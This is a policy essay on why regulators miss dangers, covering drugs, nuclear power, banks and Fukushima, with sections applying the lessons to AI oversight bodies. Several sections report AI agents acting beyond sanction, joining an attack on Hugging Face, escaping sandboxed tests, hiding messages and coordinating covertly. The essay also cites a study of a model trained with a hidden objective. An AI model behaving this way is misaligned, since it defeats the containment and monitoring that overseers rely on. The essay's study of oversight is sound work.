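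The FDA rejected the conclusion. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* quoted Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug evaluation director, as saying that it "won't approve a drug if we're not ready". *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) disputed the Carpenter team's analysis of safety. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so each side was defending its earlier position. The evidence that approvals bunch before deadlines is much stronger than the evidence that this causes harm.

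Fear of blame can also make the FDA too permissive once a drug is on sale. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, noted that the office that approved new drugs also had legal authority over them afterwards, so withdrawing one would mean admitting its own mistake. In 1963 a medical reviewer told Congress that colleagues were indifferent or hostile to attempts to reopen past decisions, and in 2004 another FDA scientist said that the reviewing division regarded an approved drug "as its own child". Carpenter acknowledged that this effect was difficult to prove. The agency also lacked the power at the time to fine companies that failed to carry out promised safety studies, and companies had not started 68% of 1,191 such commitments. Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over these studies in 2007.

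More recently, FDA decisions have become harder to predict. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that usually wants stricter drug regulation, reported in 2026 that the agency had approved a treatment for a rare folate deficiency based on published case reports and a literature review. A government press release had linked the condition to autism. The agency also refused to review a new flu vaccine, then reversed itself within days, and it issued about 20 rejections or refusals of rare-disease drugs in eight months. Political pressure that varies by product might produce all of these decisions, while caution or leniency alone would not.

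### COVID-19 tests in February 2020

American hospital and university laboratories could normally use tests of their own design without asking the FDA, because the agency chose not to enforce its rules on such tests. When the government declared on 4 February 2020 that the COVID-19 emergency justified fast authorisation of tests, the FDA expected these laboratories to apply first. This requirement delayed their tests, although the procedure was meant to speed up testing. For most of February, the only authorised test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a faulty component made it unreliable in many state laboratories. On 29 February, the FDA let qualified laboratories begin testing while they prepared their applications.

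Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who blames the FDA for keeping private firms from offering tests in these crucial weeks. He is probably right that the agency was too strict. A bad test can falsely reassure an infected person, but without enough tests the virus spread undetected. It is less clear that officials were protecting themselves, since they were applying the usual emergency procedure and the faulty component was another agency's technical failure.

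The FDA then made the opposite mistake. On 16 March it let companies sell antibody tests, which detect signs of past infection, without authorisation. Many of the tests were inaccurate, and in May the agency began requiring companies to apply for authorisation. Two senior FDA officials later wrote that the March policy had been flawed. Weeks of criticism for delay may have contributed to the policy, although officials were also eager to know how many people had been infected.

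### Do review boards only ever get stricter?

Roots of Progress, a publication that argues for faster technological progress, claims that review systems work like a ratchet. A disaster leads to a review process. When another disaster happens anyway, everyone decides the review was too lax and makes it stricter. Nobody wants to loosen it later, because that would look like not caring about safety.

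Its main example is institutional review boards, the American committees that check the ethics of research on people. It draws on Simon Whitney's book *From Oversight to Overkill* and says the boards were mostly sensible for about 25 years. Then a volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and federal officials suspended research there and at other leading centres, often over trivial breaches. The universities hired administrators whose job was to avoid any further breach. One board later wanted patients having a heart attack to read and sign a four-page consent form. Another wanted volunteers in a study of skin bacteria to be told about the risk of smallpox, which has been eradicated.

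The death happened in 2001, not in 1998 as Roots of Progress says. Officials had already suspended research at Duke University and elsewhere by then, so the death cannot have started the crackdown. Roots of Progress also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that the boards save a handful of people a year and cause 10,000 to 100,000 deaths by delaying research. Estimates like this depend on guesses about which treatments researchers would otherwise have found, so the range deserves little weight.

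Defenders can reply that tightening the rules after a disaster may be a sensible correction, because disasters often reveal something new. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a toxic liquid it had not tested, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. Thalidomide, a sedative, later harmed about 10,000 babies in Europe, but the FDA kept it off the American market.

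If regulators are learning and not just adding rules, they should also drop checks that turn out to be useless. Roots of Progress cites Jack Scannell and colleagues, who suspect that a standard test for chemicals that cause mutations adds little to drug safety but still stops some drugs. Rules do sometimes loosen. In 2019, federal rules stopped requiring yearly re-review of many low-risk studies on people, but this loosening was much slower than the earlier tightening. Officials had first suggested such changes in 2011, whereas the suspension at Johns Hopkins came within weeks of the volunteer's death.

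### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap, clean electricity, according to a Roots of Progress article. The NRC requires operators to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The article argues that this rule lets the NRC demand more safety whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper, until the saving disappears.

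The argument goes too far, because the NRC's rule tells operators to weigh the cost of an improvement against its benefit, so a cheaper reactor does not automatically have to meet a stricter standard. Roots of Progress itself notes that other countries and the US Navy follow the same principle, and that some apply it more flexibly. It also traces the rise in costs to the late 1960s, before the NRC opened in 1975. Stricter rules therefore began under its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which had the job of promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it. Congress split up the commission partly because the two jobs conflicted. High interest rates, slower growth in electricity demand and poor management of construction also made reactors less attractive.

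Politicians have nevertheless accepted much of the criticism. The ADVANCE Act, a bipartisan 2024 law, required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that it would license reactors efficiently and not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations, reconsider the principle on radiation exposure, and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners.

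These measures put different kinds of pressure on staff. The ADVANCE Act gives them a public reason to consider the harm caused by delay. After a dismissal, they may instead conclude that disagreement is dangerous, which could discourage sound objections as easily as trivial ones. The FDA's experience also suggests checking the effect of the new deadline by seeing whether approvals bunch just before it and whether those reactors need more corrections later. Faster approvals alone will not prove that the order worked, since the NRC approved a NuScale reactor design ahead of schedule in May 2025 after doing nearly all of the review before the order.

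### Britain's growth duty

British ministers have asked regulators to pay more attention to the downsides of caution. Under a 2015 law, many regulators must consider the desirability of promoting economic growth. The duty covers the Information Commissioner's Office and, since 2024, Ofcom. Under the official guidance, the duty does not excuse neglecting necessary protections.

In the model, this duty raises b. Whether that helps depends on how the regulator was already making decisions, not just on the wording of the law. If the regulator has been ignoring the harm from delay, the duty brings its decisions closer to what society needs, but if it was already weighing both harms fairly, the duty makes it too permissive.

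Personal consequences may matter more. In January 2025 ministers replaced the chair of the competition regulator because they wanted more emphasis on growth, and chose a former head of Amazon's British business as his interim successor. Other regulators will have noticed, but there is little evidence so far that the pressure has stopped them acting on AI. In January 2026, for example, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images produced by its chatbot Grok. Investigations that officials decided not to open would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely hear about them.

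### How the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI

The American institute received much more direct instructions. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring some developers to report safety tests. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June, Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit them.

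*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes the new remit as centred on standards and innovation, with evaluations concentrated on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. Under that limit, staff may have no reason to look for a danger until someone else has demonstrated it. For example, loss of control over AI agents was harder to demonstrate in 2025 than after the attack on Hugging Face a year later.

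CAISI cannot block a model, so political pressure can only affect what it tests and what it says. Its staff have reason to fear displeasing the White House, which removed a director for having worked at Anthropic. The removal does not show that anyone has softened a finding, and this is hard to check because the center has stopped publishing its research.

The administration has also restricted AI when it saw a threat to national security, as it did with export controls on two Anthropic models. The center's new priorities are therefore better understood as a political choice about which dangers matter than as a general preference for allowing release.

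A new president could reverse that choice in a day, but the habits it created could remain. If CAISI spends four years hiring cyber and weapons specialists and building tests only for those risks, staff may still see these as the center's proper work after the order is revoked. The Fed's supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank described a similar habit of demanding stronger proof than any written policy required. If a later government widens CAISI's remit, it will be easier to tell whether staff are following orders or habit. If they have enough money and time but keep running the same tests, habit will be the more likely explanation.

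### Would drug-style approval suit frontier models?

Political pressure can easily redirect an institute that only gives advice, so one alternative is to give a regulator the power to keep a model off the market. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the FDA's system would work for frontier models. Under this system, which the paper calls approval regulation, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company can go ahead. The testing and the approval decision reinforce each other. A company that needs approval runs more tests than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods. It also has reason to behave well, because it will need approval for its next product.

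The system works for drugs because a molecule is easy to identify, regulators know when a trial is taking place, and doctors have studied common dangers such as liver damage for decades. Carpenter and Ezell found frontier AI a poor fit in several ways:

- Other companies can change a model after release by training it further or connecting it to new tools. It is then unclear whether the changed model needs a new approval.
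- A failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model or use it unsafely. A regulator that acted only before release might act too late.
- Regulators do not know all the ways in which AI could cause harm, and cannot assign reliable probabilities to many of those they do know. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before 2008, stress tests in housing finance did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.
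- A developer might train a model secretly or in a country with weaker rules.

Some of these difficulties may shrink. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, which regulators might be able to detect, and the high cost could leave only a few companies to watch. Competition between countries also does not always weaken rules. European drug regulation was once laxer than American but moved towards the American standard.

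Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk to be the greatest obstacles to an approval system for AI. Even the FDA struggles with enforcement. They cite a study of drugs it approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. But they do not rule out approval. American drug law began in 1906 without any power to block a drug, and the FDA's present system developed over most of a century. They suggest that governments could first learn from lighter measures, such as registration and incident reports.

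*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft (Carpenter, 2024), added that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so governments could try parts of the system without committing to all of it. The slow loosening of research ethics rules is a reason to doubt this. Carpenter and Ezell also raise a more serious objection to learning gradually: a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough.

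Requiring approval for new models would also expose officials to more blame for accidents. An adviser at CAISI can say that she had no power to stop a dangerous model, but an official who approved it cannot. Fear of that blame might make the official too cautious about new models. She might also be reluctant to reopen her own decision once a model was on the market, as the FDA's reviewers reportedly were. Medical experts responded to that problem by proposing a drug safety office independent of the one that approves drugs. An AI regulator with a similar veto would have the same reason to let different people decide whether an approved model should stay on the market.

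## How to tell a bad habit from a lack of money, powers or luck

Most of what the public knows about failing regulators comes from inquiries into disasters. An inquiry works backwards from the disaster, so it finds the warnings that proved right. It rarely counts the warnings that looked just as serious at the time but were not followed by a disaster.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 warnings a year, ten of them about real dangers. It has time to investigate only 100 properly, and its staff choose so well that these include eight of the ten. Only two of the 900 warnings they set aside are about real dangers. If one of those dangers then becomes a disaster, an inquiry will find that someone had predicted it in a memo and an official had filed the memo away. This will look like negligence even though the staff chose well.

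Knowing the outcome also changes how experts judge other people's conduct. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in medical cases. Some read that the patient's injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, with all other facts the same. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

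A fair comparison must include warnings that no harm followed and similar offices where nothing went wrong. Ideally, the assessors should not know how each case ended. They also need enough cases to rule out bad luck. If an office decides 100 cases a year and has a 1% chance of getting each one badly wrong, it has a 63% chance of at least one serious mistake in a year (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

### Two agencies examining the same banks

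American bank supervision allows an unusually fair comparison between two sets of regulators. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many of the smaller state-licensed banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both rate a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble) under the same rules. The turns follow a set schedule, so the bank's condition should not explain why one side is consistently stricter.

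*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used confidential bank ratings from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners made 38%. If they had been equally strict, each group would have made about half. State examiners also made 55% of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal downgrades.

Agarwal and colleagues then looked at why the gap was wider in some states than in others:

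- It was about 50% wider when local unemployment was unusually high (one standard deviation above average). State examiners may have gone easier on banks to protect local jobs and lending.
- It was narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training or had more experienced examiners.
- It had no systematic connection with the number of examiners per bank or the size of the budget relative to the banks' assets.
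- It was narrower where more examiners later found jobs in finance, which is the opposite of what the usual revolving-door theory predicts.

These results suggest that a state with lenient examiners should spend extra money on training before it hires more people. But they are correlations across states, not experimental findings. The result on later jobs is also ambiguous, because Agarwal and colleagues use the same figure as a sign of examiners' quality.

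The stricter examiner is not necessarily more accurate. Banks that federal examiners had rated much more harshly than state examiners were more likely to become "problem banks" later, which suggests that the states had been too lenient. However, a bank counts as a problem bank when examiners rate it 4 or 5, so strict examiners partly create the result that seems to prove them right. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in the working version of their paper that inconsistent supervision harms regulation, but in the published abstract (2014) they wrote only that it "may" do so.

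Researchers still use this rotation to study supervision, but a discussion at Columbia SIPA (2026) points out that the rotation stops when a bank gets into trouble. The comparison therefore covers the banks where mistakes matter least at the time. Outsiders also struggle to check the results. CSBS (2012), the state supervisors' professional association, objected to an early draft but had no access to the ratings.

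The gap appeared across 15 years and many examiners, so a few lenient individuals cannot explain it. Individual examiners also matter. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) found in *Weighted Noise* that banks with tougher examiners raised capital and cut lending for years afterwards. But examiners' personal judgement helped predict which banks would deteriorate, so an agency that removed all of it would lose useful information.

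### Licences for invented companies

Auditors can also test a regulator by giving it a case they know it should reject. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has done this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and to the states that license radioactive materials on its behalf. Hospitals and industry use these materials, but a terrorist could use ordinary explosives to spread them in a "dirty bomb".

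In 2007 undercover investigators posed as West Virginia businessmen and obtained an NRC licence with only a post office box, a telephone number and a fax machine, according to PBS News Hour's *Sting Uncovers Gaps in Government Oversight of Dirty Bomb Components* (2007). They also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew that application when its staff said they would visit the company's office first. The NRC later told its own staff and the states to visit unknown applicants and stop assuming they were acting in good faith.

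GAO's *NRC Has Enhanced the Controls of Dangerous Radioactive Materials, but Vulnerabilities Remain* (2016) describes a second test. Investigators set up three companies in empty rented premises, which they did nothing to make look like working businesses. Two regulators refused a licence, one because it could not verify the work history of the company's invented safety officer and the other because it wanted to see the equipment in place. An official at the third regulator accepted promises that the company would build its facilities and hire staff later, and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. The investigators altered the licence and used the original and altered versions to get two suppliers to agree to sell them radioactive material. The combined orders would have given them a more dangerous quantity than the licence allowed.

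The official had the power to refuse the licence but issued it while standing in an empty building. Two other regulators had refused under the same national guidance. More money would probably not have changed the result, since the visit had already taken place. The remaining explanations are a habit of trusting applicants and one person's poor judgement, and a single visit cannot show which is right. White (2016), an NRC health physicist, replied that GAO had succeeded in only one of its three attempts to get a licence. But three attempts are too few to be reassuring, because one success in three is statistically compatible with regulators failing anywhere from about 1% to 91% of the time.

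GAO's result also casts doubt on the NRC's routine reviews of the state programmes. The regulator that issued the licence was rated satisfactory in every area at its latest review. One of the two that refused had recently been under heightened oversight because of problems that included the qualifications of its licensing staff. That oversight may have made it more careful.

The altered licence, by contrast, worked because suppliers did not have to check with the regulator that a licence for this quantity was genuine. In 2009, NRC staff had recommended tracking such material in a national database, but the commissioners split two to two and the proposal failed. The staff had noticed the danger, so the gap came from the commissioners' decision. In a later test, GAO used forged licences to order material from two suppliers. According to the NRC, a third order failed because someone recognised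 the forgery. Retraining inspectors alone after the 2016 report would have left this route open.

### What staff report

Staff often know about a problem long before an inquiry begins. In 2002 the inspector general of the US health department surveyed 846 FDA drug reviewers, and about 400 answered. About 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend its approval, despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. Around two-thirds were less than fully confident in how the agency monitored drugs already on sale. The survey took place two years before the maker of the popular painkiller Vioxx withdrew it for raising the risk of heart attacks and strokes, so that scandal cannot have influenced the answers.

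More than half the reviewers did not reply, however. If none of those who didn't reply had felt pressure, the true figure would be about 8%, and if all of them had, about 61%. In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, asked about 5,900 FDA scientists about political interference, and only about one in six answered. Survey answers also reflect what staff believe, which may be wrong. A reviewer who lost an argument about a good drug might honestly describe the outcome as pressure.

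Surveys are more useful when repeated. If staff report the same pressure in 2030 as in 2026, even though half of the original staff have left, the cause is probably in the institution. It can also help to ask about resources, because reviewers who say "I had no time to check" have a different problem from those who say "my manager did not want to know".

Written dissents give dates and details that a survey cannot. In January 2012 a fault at the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois showed that its safety systems could fail to detect a partial loss of outside power. Four years later, seven NRC engineers, acting as private citizens, petitioned their own agency to order plants to fix this weakness or shut down. The NRC had known about the weakness since the fault and had the power to order repairs, so neither ignorance nor weak law explains why it hadn't. But the industry had agreed to a voluntary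 programme of fixes, which gave NRC managers another reason to wait. The petition therefore records a disagreement about urgency, and the engineers could have been wrong.

An office with no dissents on file may be healthy, or its staff may be afraid to write them. An anonymous staff survey would help to tell which.

### What foreign reviewers saw in Japan

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off the power that cooled its reactors. Three of them melted down. In June 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency had sent foreign regulators to review Japan's nuclear oversight. They found that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety, and judged its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, to be effectively independent of the office that promoted nuclear power, although both belonged to the economy ministry. They suggested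 making this independence clearer in law.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reached almost the opposite conclusion in July 2012. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand, but it did not report this to the regulator until four days before the disaster.

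The two reports differ partly because they used different methods. The foreign reviewers came at Japan's invitation and mainly compared laws and procedures with international standards. The commission interviewed more than 1,000 people and had legal powers to demand documents. It also knew what had happened, so it could pick out the important warning in the files. Peer reviewers could narrow this gap by choosing files at random and following each warning to a decision.

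In the English edition, the commission's chair, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He blamed habits he considered part of the national culture, including obedience and reluctance to question authority, and wrote that other Japanese people might well have done the same in those posts. The Japanese edition did not make this argument in the same terms.

The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming culture lets individuals escape responsibility. National culture also cannot explain why Japanese companies behaved differently from one another. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but survived, largely because its builders had put it on higher ground. The owner of the Tokai No. 2 plant raised a protective wall after the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate, and the wall saved some of the plant's emergency power. Regulators outside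 Japan have also underestimated floods, as when a storm flooded France's Blayais plant in 1999.

These comparisons are imperfect, because Onagawa stands on a coast with a well-known history of large tsunamis, which made caution easier to justify. But they weaken the cultural explanation, and simpler ones remain. The regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it had no clear legal power to make existing plants meet new standards. Its officials also changed posts every few years, as is usual in Japanese ministries, so its deference to the industry lasted through many changes of staff. Japan replaced the regulator in 2012.

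Luck also makes it harder to judge a regulator. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state was not liable to Fukushima evacuees, because a seawall built for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the much larger one that came. The ruling concerns what a seawall would have achieved, so it does not excuse the regulator for failing to ask what else might keep the power on.

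### Five questions to ask about a failure

The questions below help to narrow down the cause of a failure.

| Question | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the body hold the information? | Look at its access, its tests and how it receives reports | Ignorance does not explain the failure |
| Did it have the power to act? | Weak law may be enough to explain inaction | Look at money, orders and habit |
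| Did another body act differently on the same facts? | The case may have been hard for anyone | The facts left room for a different decision |
| Did the pattern survive a change of staff? | Individuals may be responsible | Look for a habit, a standing order or an incentive |
| Would more money have changed the outcome? | A shortage is not the main cause | Try funding before reorganising |

The last question is the easiest to answer carelessly, because any office could do more with a larger budget. It helps to look at what the office did with the resources it already had. New York City's consumer department, for example, did not use the free technical advice available to it.

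A claim that habit caused a failure should also have its own evidence. A failure that law and money do not seem to explain may still have another cause, such as an unrecorded order from a minister. Better evidence of habit would be a routine that continued after its original reason had gone, or an official who cannot say why the office works as it does.

### British regulators' warning about AI agents

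On 31 March 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, published *The Future of Agentic AI*. The paper warned that AI agents might develop hidden ways of communicating to pursue shared goals, and that a network of agents could cause harm even if each one looked harmless by itself. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and agents in AISI's tests left messages and accounts that later agents used.

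The forum had relevant information, but much less than hindsight suggests. It based its warning on experiments in which agents kept prices high without being told to, and on research showing that models can hide messages in ordinary text. All the price-fixing results came from simulations. The paper also covers many other risks, including customers being unable to switch provider and people losing the skills to question what they see online. Even so, at least one reader noticed the warning before the summer. On 9 April, Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) said that the findings on collusion and hidden messages "sit half-buried" in the paper.

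The paper's cybersecurity section describes a real attack in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Hidden coordination is discussed mainly in the competition section, which uses trading as the example. The July attack combined both dangers. Dividing the paper by subject may have made this combination harder to see, especially as the forum limited itself to risks its members had a mandate to address.

The four regulators' limited powers explain most of what they could not do next. The competition regulator can act against price-fixing and the data protection regulator against misuse of personal data, but none of the four oversees how an AI developer tests its agents. Where they did have a role, they took some action alongside the warning. For example, the competition regulator had recently published guidance on collusion between pricing algorithms. The EU AI Office questioned developers after the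 attack, but it had new legal powers to do so, which makes its response a poor guide to whether the British regulators could have done more.

Extra money might have paid for experiments on how agents coordinate, but it would not have given any of the four authority over OpenAI's tests. It is too early to tell whether a pattern has survived a change of staff.

Habit could still explain how the forum used the freedom it had. The paper says that it is not policy and that members will monitor developments. For 2026–27, the forum planned to study how people interact with devices, consumer robots, and what consumers may experience in the near future. None of these topics centres on coordination between agents. Regulators do not need new powers to change a research programme or to share their concerns with AISI. Keeping the same programme after July would be evidence of habit if the forum did not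 consider changing it, but a reasonable division of labour if the forum considered a change and left the work to AISI, which has better access to models.

### Using these methods on AI regulators

Incident reports are the best chance for a comparison like the one between bank examiners. From 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to offices in California, New York and the EU. An auditor could compare how soon each office asked a question, what it asked and whether it acted. Comparing questions would be fairer than comparing fines, because the offices have different powers. The European rules on high-risk systems will later allow a closer comparison, because authorities in 27 countries will enforce the same law.

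With a government's permission, auditors could also test an office covertly. They could send it an invented incident report and see whether it reached someone who understood it, or give its evaluators a model with a planted fault. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Applied to a regulator, the same design could show whether its staff miss faults because they lack skill or because companies give them too little access.

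Staff surveys would be cheap, but in a safety unit of about 40 people, a manager could guess who wrote a particular answer. An outside body should therefore collect the replies and publish only totals. AISI already plans to have METR peer-review its July tests. A broader review could also cover evaluations in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

Much of the necessary data is missing or confidential. Outsiders cannot see how many warnings each office received, when they arrived, which ones staff dismissed and why, or how often a manager changed an evaluator's conclusion. They would also need figures on staff turnover and how long each investigation took. An office could start by keeping a dated log of every serious warning, including those it decided not to pursue, and letting an auditor read it. AISI's search through its past evaluations could supply some of these figures, because it covers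 runs that raised no alarm at the time.

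## What has been tried to correct these habits

Governments have tried to address the causes of missed dangers by changing who pays inspectors, how long inspectors stay with one company, how an agency divides its work, and who has to respond to a warning. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator altogether. Good evidence supports some of these remedies, but nearly all of it comes from outside AI.

### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

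The best evidence is about private auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there must hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, picked at random, four things changed:

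- The factory no longer chose its auditor, who was drawn by lot.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technicians returned to some factories and repeated the measurements, which is called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Auditors had typically recorded a number just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, they were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

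The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, that would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. The dishonesty of individual auditors therefore does not explain the false reports, and replacing those auditors would probably not have helped.

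The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. The new arrangement cost more, because the fixed fee was higher than most factories had been paying and the back-checks needed funding. But spending more on ordinary inspections did less good. In another Gujarat experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues roughly doubled the number of inspections at some factories, and pollution barely changed. Officials were already sending inspectors to the factories they suspected most, so the extra visits went mostly to factories with less pollution to find.

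This approach would be harder to apply to AI. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions in an afternoon, and another can repeat the measurement. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, the work takes weeks, and two good teams may honestly disagree about the result. Still, a government could pick an evaluator at random from a list of five and pay a second one to repeat a tenth of the tests. That would at least show whether the first team had reported its results accurately.

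### Rotation and cooling-off rules

Rotation moves inspectors to a different company after a fixed time, before they become too familiar with the first. The restaurant and factory studies described earlier support rotation, because inspectors found less, or judged less reliably, on repeat visits. Cooling-off rules address job offers by making officials wait before joining a company they have overseen.

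The US Congress barred senior bank examiners from working for a bank for a year after supervising it. The rule followed a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington. The federal examiner in charge of Riggs took a job there in 2002. Two years later, Senate investigators concluded that he had become more of an advocate for the bank than its regulator.

There is little direct evidence that cooling-off rules change examiners' decisions. An official can wait out a one-year ban, or immediately join a competitor of the company the ban covers. The patent study also found that examiners were lenient towards firms located near their future employer, which a ban on joining one particular company would not prevent.

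Both remedies reduce a regulator's expertise, and a natural experiment from 1983 suggests that losing expertise can do serious harm. The federal office that supervised savings banks in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas that year, and most of its examiners did not follow. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that savings banks in those states then took more risks and failed more often than similar ones elsewhere. The move also reduced the number of examinations, so lost experience was not the only cause.

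Rotating staff could have greater drawbacks in AI regulation than in banking. A bank examiner who needs a year to understand a bank and stays for five spends a fifth of her time learning, while an AI evaluator who needs six months to understand a company's systems and moves on after 18 months spends a third. A long cooling-off period would also put off recruits whose skills may be out of date by the time it ends. One compromise is to keep the evaluator on the same company but have someone new check a sample of her work.

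Rotation does not cure every kind of deference either, as Japan's frequently rotated nuclear officials showed before Fukushima.

### Teams built around one harm

Most agencies divide their staff by method, with one department for inspections, another for licences and a third for court cases. A danger that involves all three may get little attention from any of them. Malcolm Sparrow, a former British detective who teaches at Harvard, proposed in *The Regulatory Craft* (2000) that agencies form temporary teams, each responsible for reducing one specific harm.

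A team first defines the harm narrowly and decides how to measure it. It then designs a response, adjusts it if the measure does not improve, and closes when the harm has fallen far enough. This is meant to prevent goal displacement, because the team has to report whether the harm fell and not just how many inspections it carried out.

In one of Sparrow's cases, drug smugglers in the 1990s drove up to American border posts from Mexico and then accelerated past the inspectors. The US Customs Service looked at how the drivers escaped, instead of adding searches and counting arrests, and put concrete barriers beyond the booths so that cars had to weave through slowly. Fewer drivers tried to escape this way afterwards, but smugglers may have moved the same drugs into lorries. In that case, the barriers reduced the escapes without reducing the supply of drugs.

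Prevented harm is hard to measure even without that kind of displacement. An agency usually forms a team when a problem is at its worst. If incidents jump by chance from their usual 20 a month to 40, they will probably fall again whatever the team does. It helps to compare the results with those in similar places where the agency did nothing new.

Researchers have made such comparisons for problem-oriented policing, a closely related method. A 2020 review by Joshua Hinkle and colleagues combined 34 studies and found that this kind of policing reduced crime and disorder by about a third relative to comparison areas. However, these comparisons were possible because crimes are common enough to count.

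Some AI dangers can be counted. A team responsible for agents that escape from tests could start from AISI's figure of 10 out of 122 runs with unsanctioned actions, about 8%, and see whether later tests did better. It would need network engineers, evaluators and lawyers, who currently work separately. A team for biological weapons would have nothing to count until a disaster happened, so it would have to measure something earlier, such as how often models give dangerous instructions. Each team also takes people away from routine work, and a unit of 40 could probably support only three or four teams.

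### Deadlines and preset triggers

An office that keeps asking for more evidence may need a deadline, but the consequence of missing it matters as much as the date. A 1976 American law let a company start making a new chemical after 90 days unless the EPA objected, so delay favoured the company. Congress changed the law in 2016, and production now can't begin until the EPA reaches a decision. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office reported that the EPA had typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time since the change.

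The old rule could let a dangerous chemical through before the EPA had finished reviewing it, while the new one makes companies wait when the EPA is short of staff. Deadlines can also rush decisions, as the bunching of FDA approvals just before deadlines suggests.

Preset triggers require a regulator to take specified action when a measurement crosses a line. Congress introduced them for American bank supervisors in 1991, after supervisors had let insolvent savings banks stay open through the 1980s. As a bank's capital falls, supervisors must impose stricter limits on the bank. If its tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets, they normally have 90 days to take control of it.

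The triggers did not prevent heavy losses after 2008. GAO found in 2011 that capital tends to fall only after other signs of trouble have appeared, and recommended adding other measures. The same weakness appeared at Silicon Valley Bank, whose official capital looked healthy almost until it failed because the rules let it leave out most of the losses on its bonds. Its examiners therefore had to rely on their own judgement, which the triggers were supposed to make less important.

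Mehta proposes adapting these bank rules to the AI systems that companies use internally. One of his measures multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many other systems it can reach. A higher result would automatically bring stricter controls, such as network isolation and outside audits. Controls would also tighten at once if an evaluation result crossed a danger threshold the company had declared beforehand.

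Mehta's proposed scoring system would remove some of the discretion that slows regulators down, but its results depend heavily on the reach score. If a company moves a model into a sealed test environment and its reach score drops from 0.5 to 0.01, its total falls by 98%. That drop could be misleading, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be in such an environment. Mehta anticipates this problem and sets a minimum reach score for very capable models. Nobody has tried the system, and he suggests starting with a voluntary pilot.

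### Dissent channels and devil's advocates

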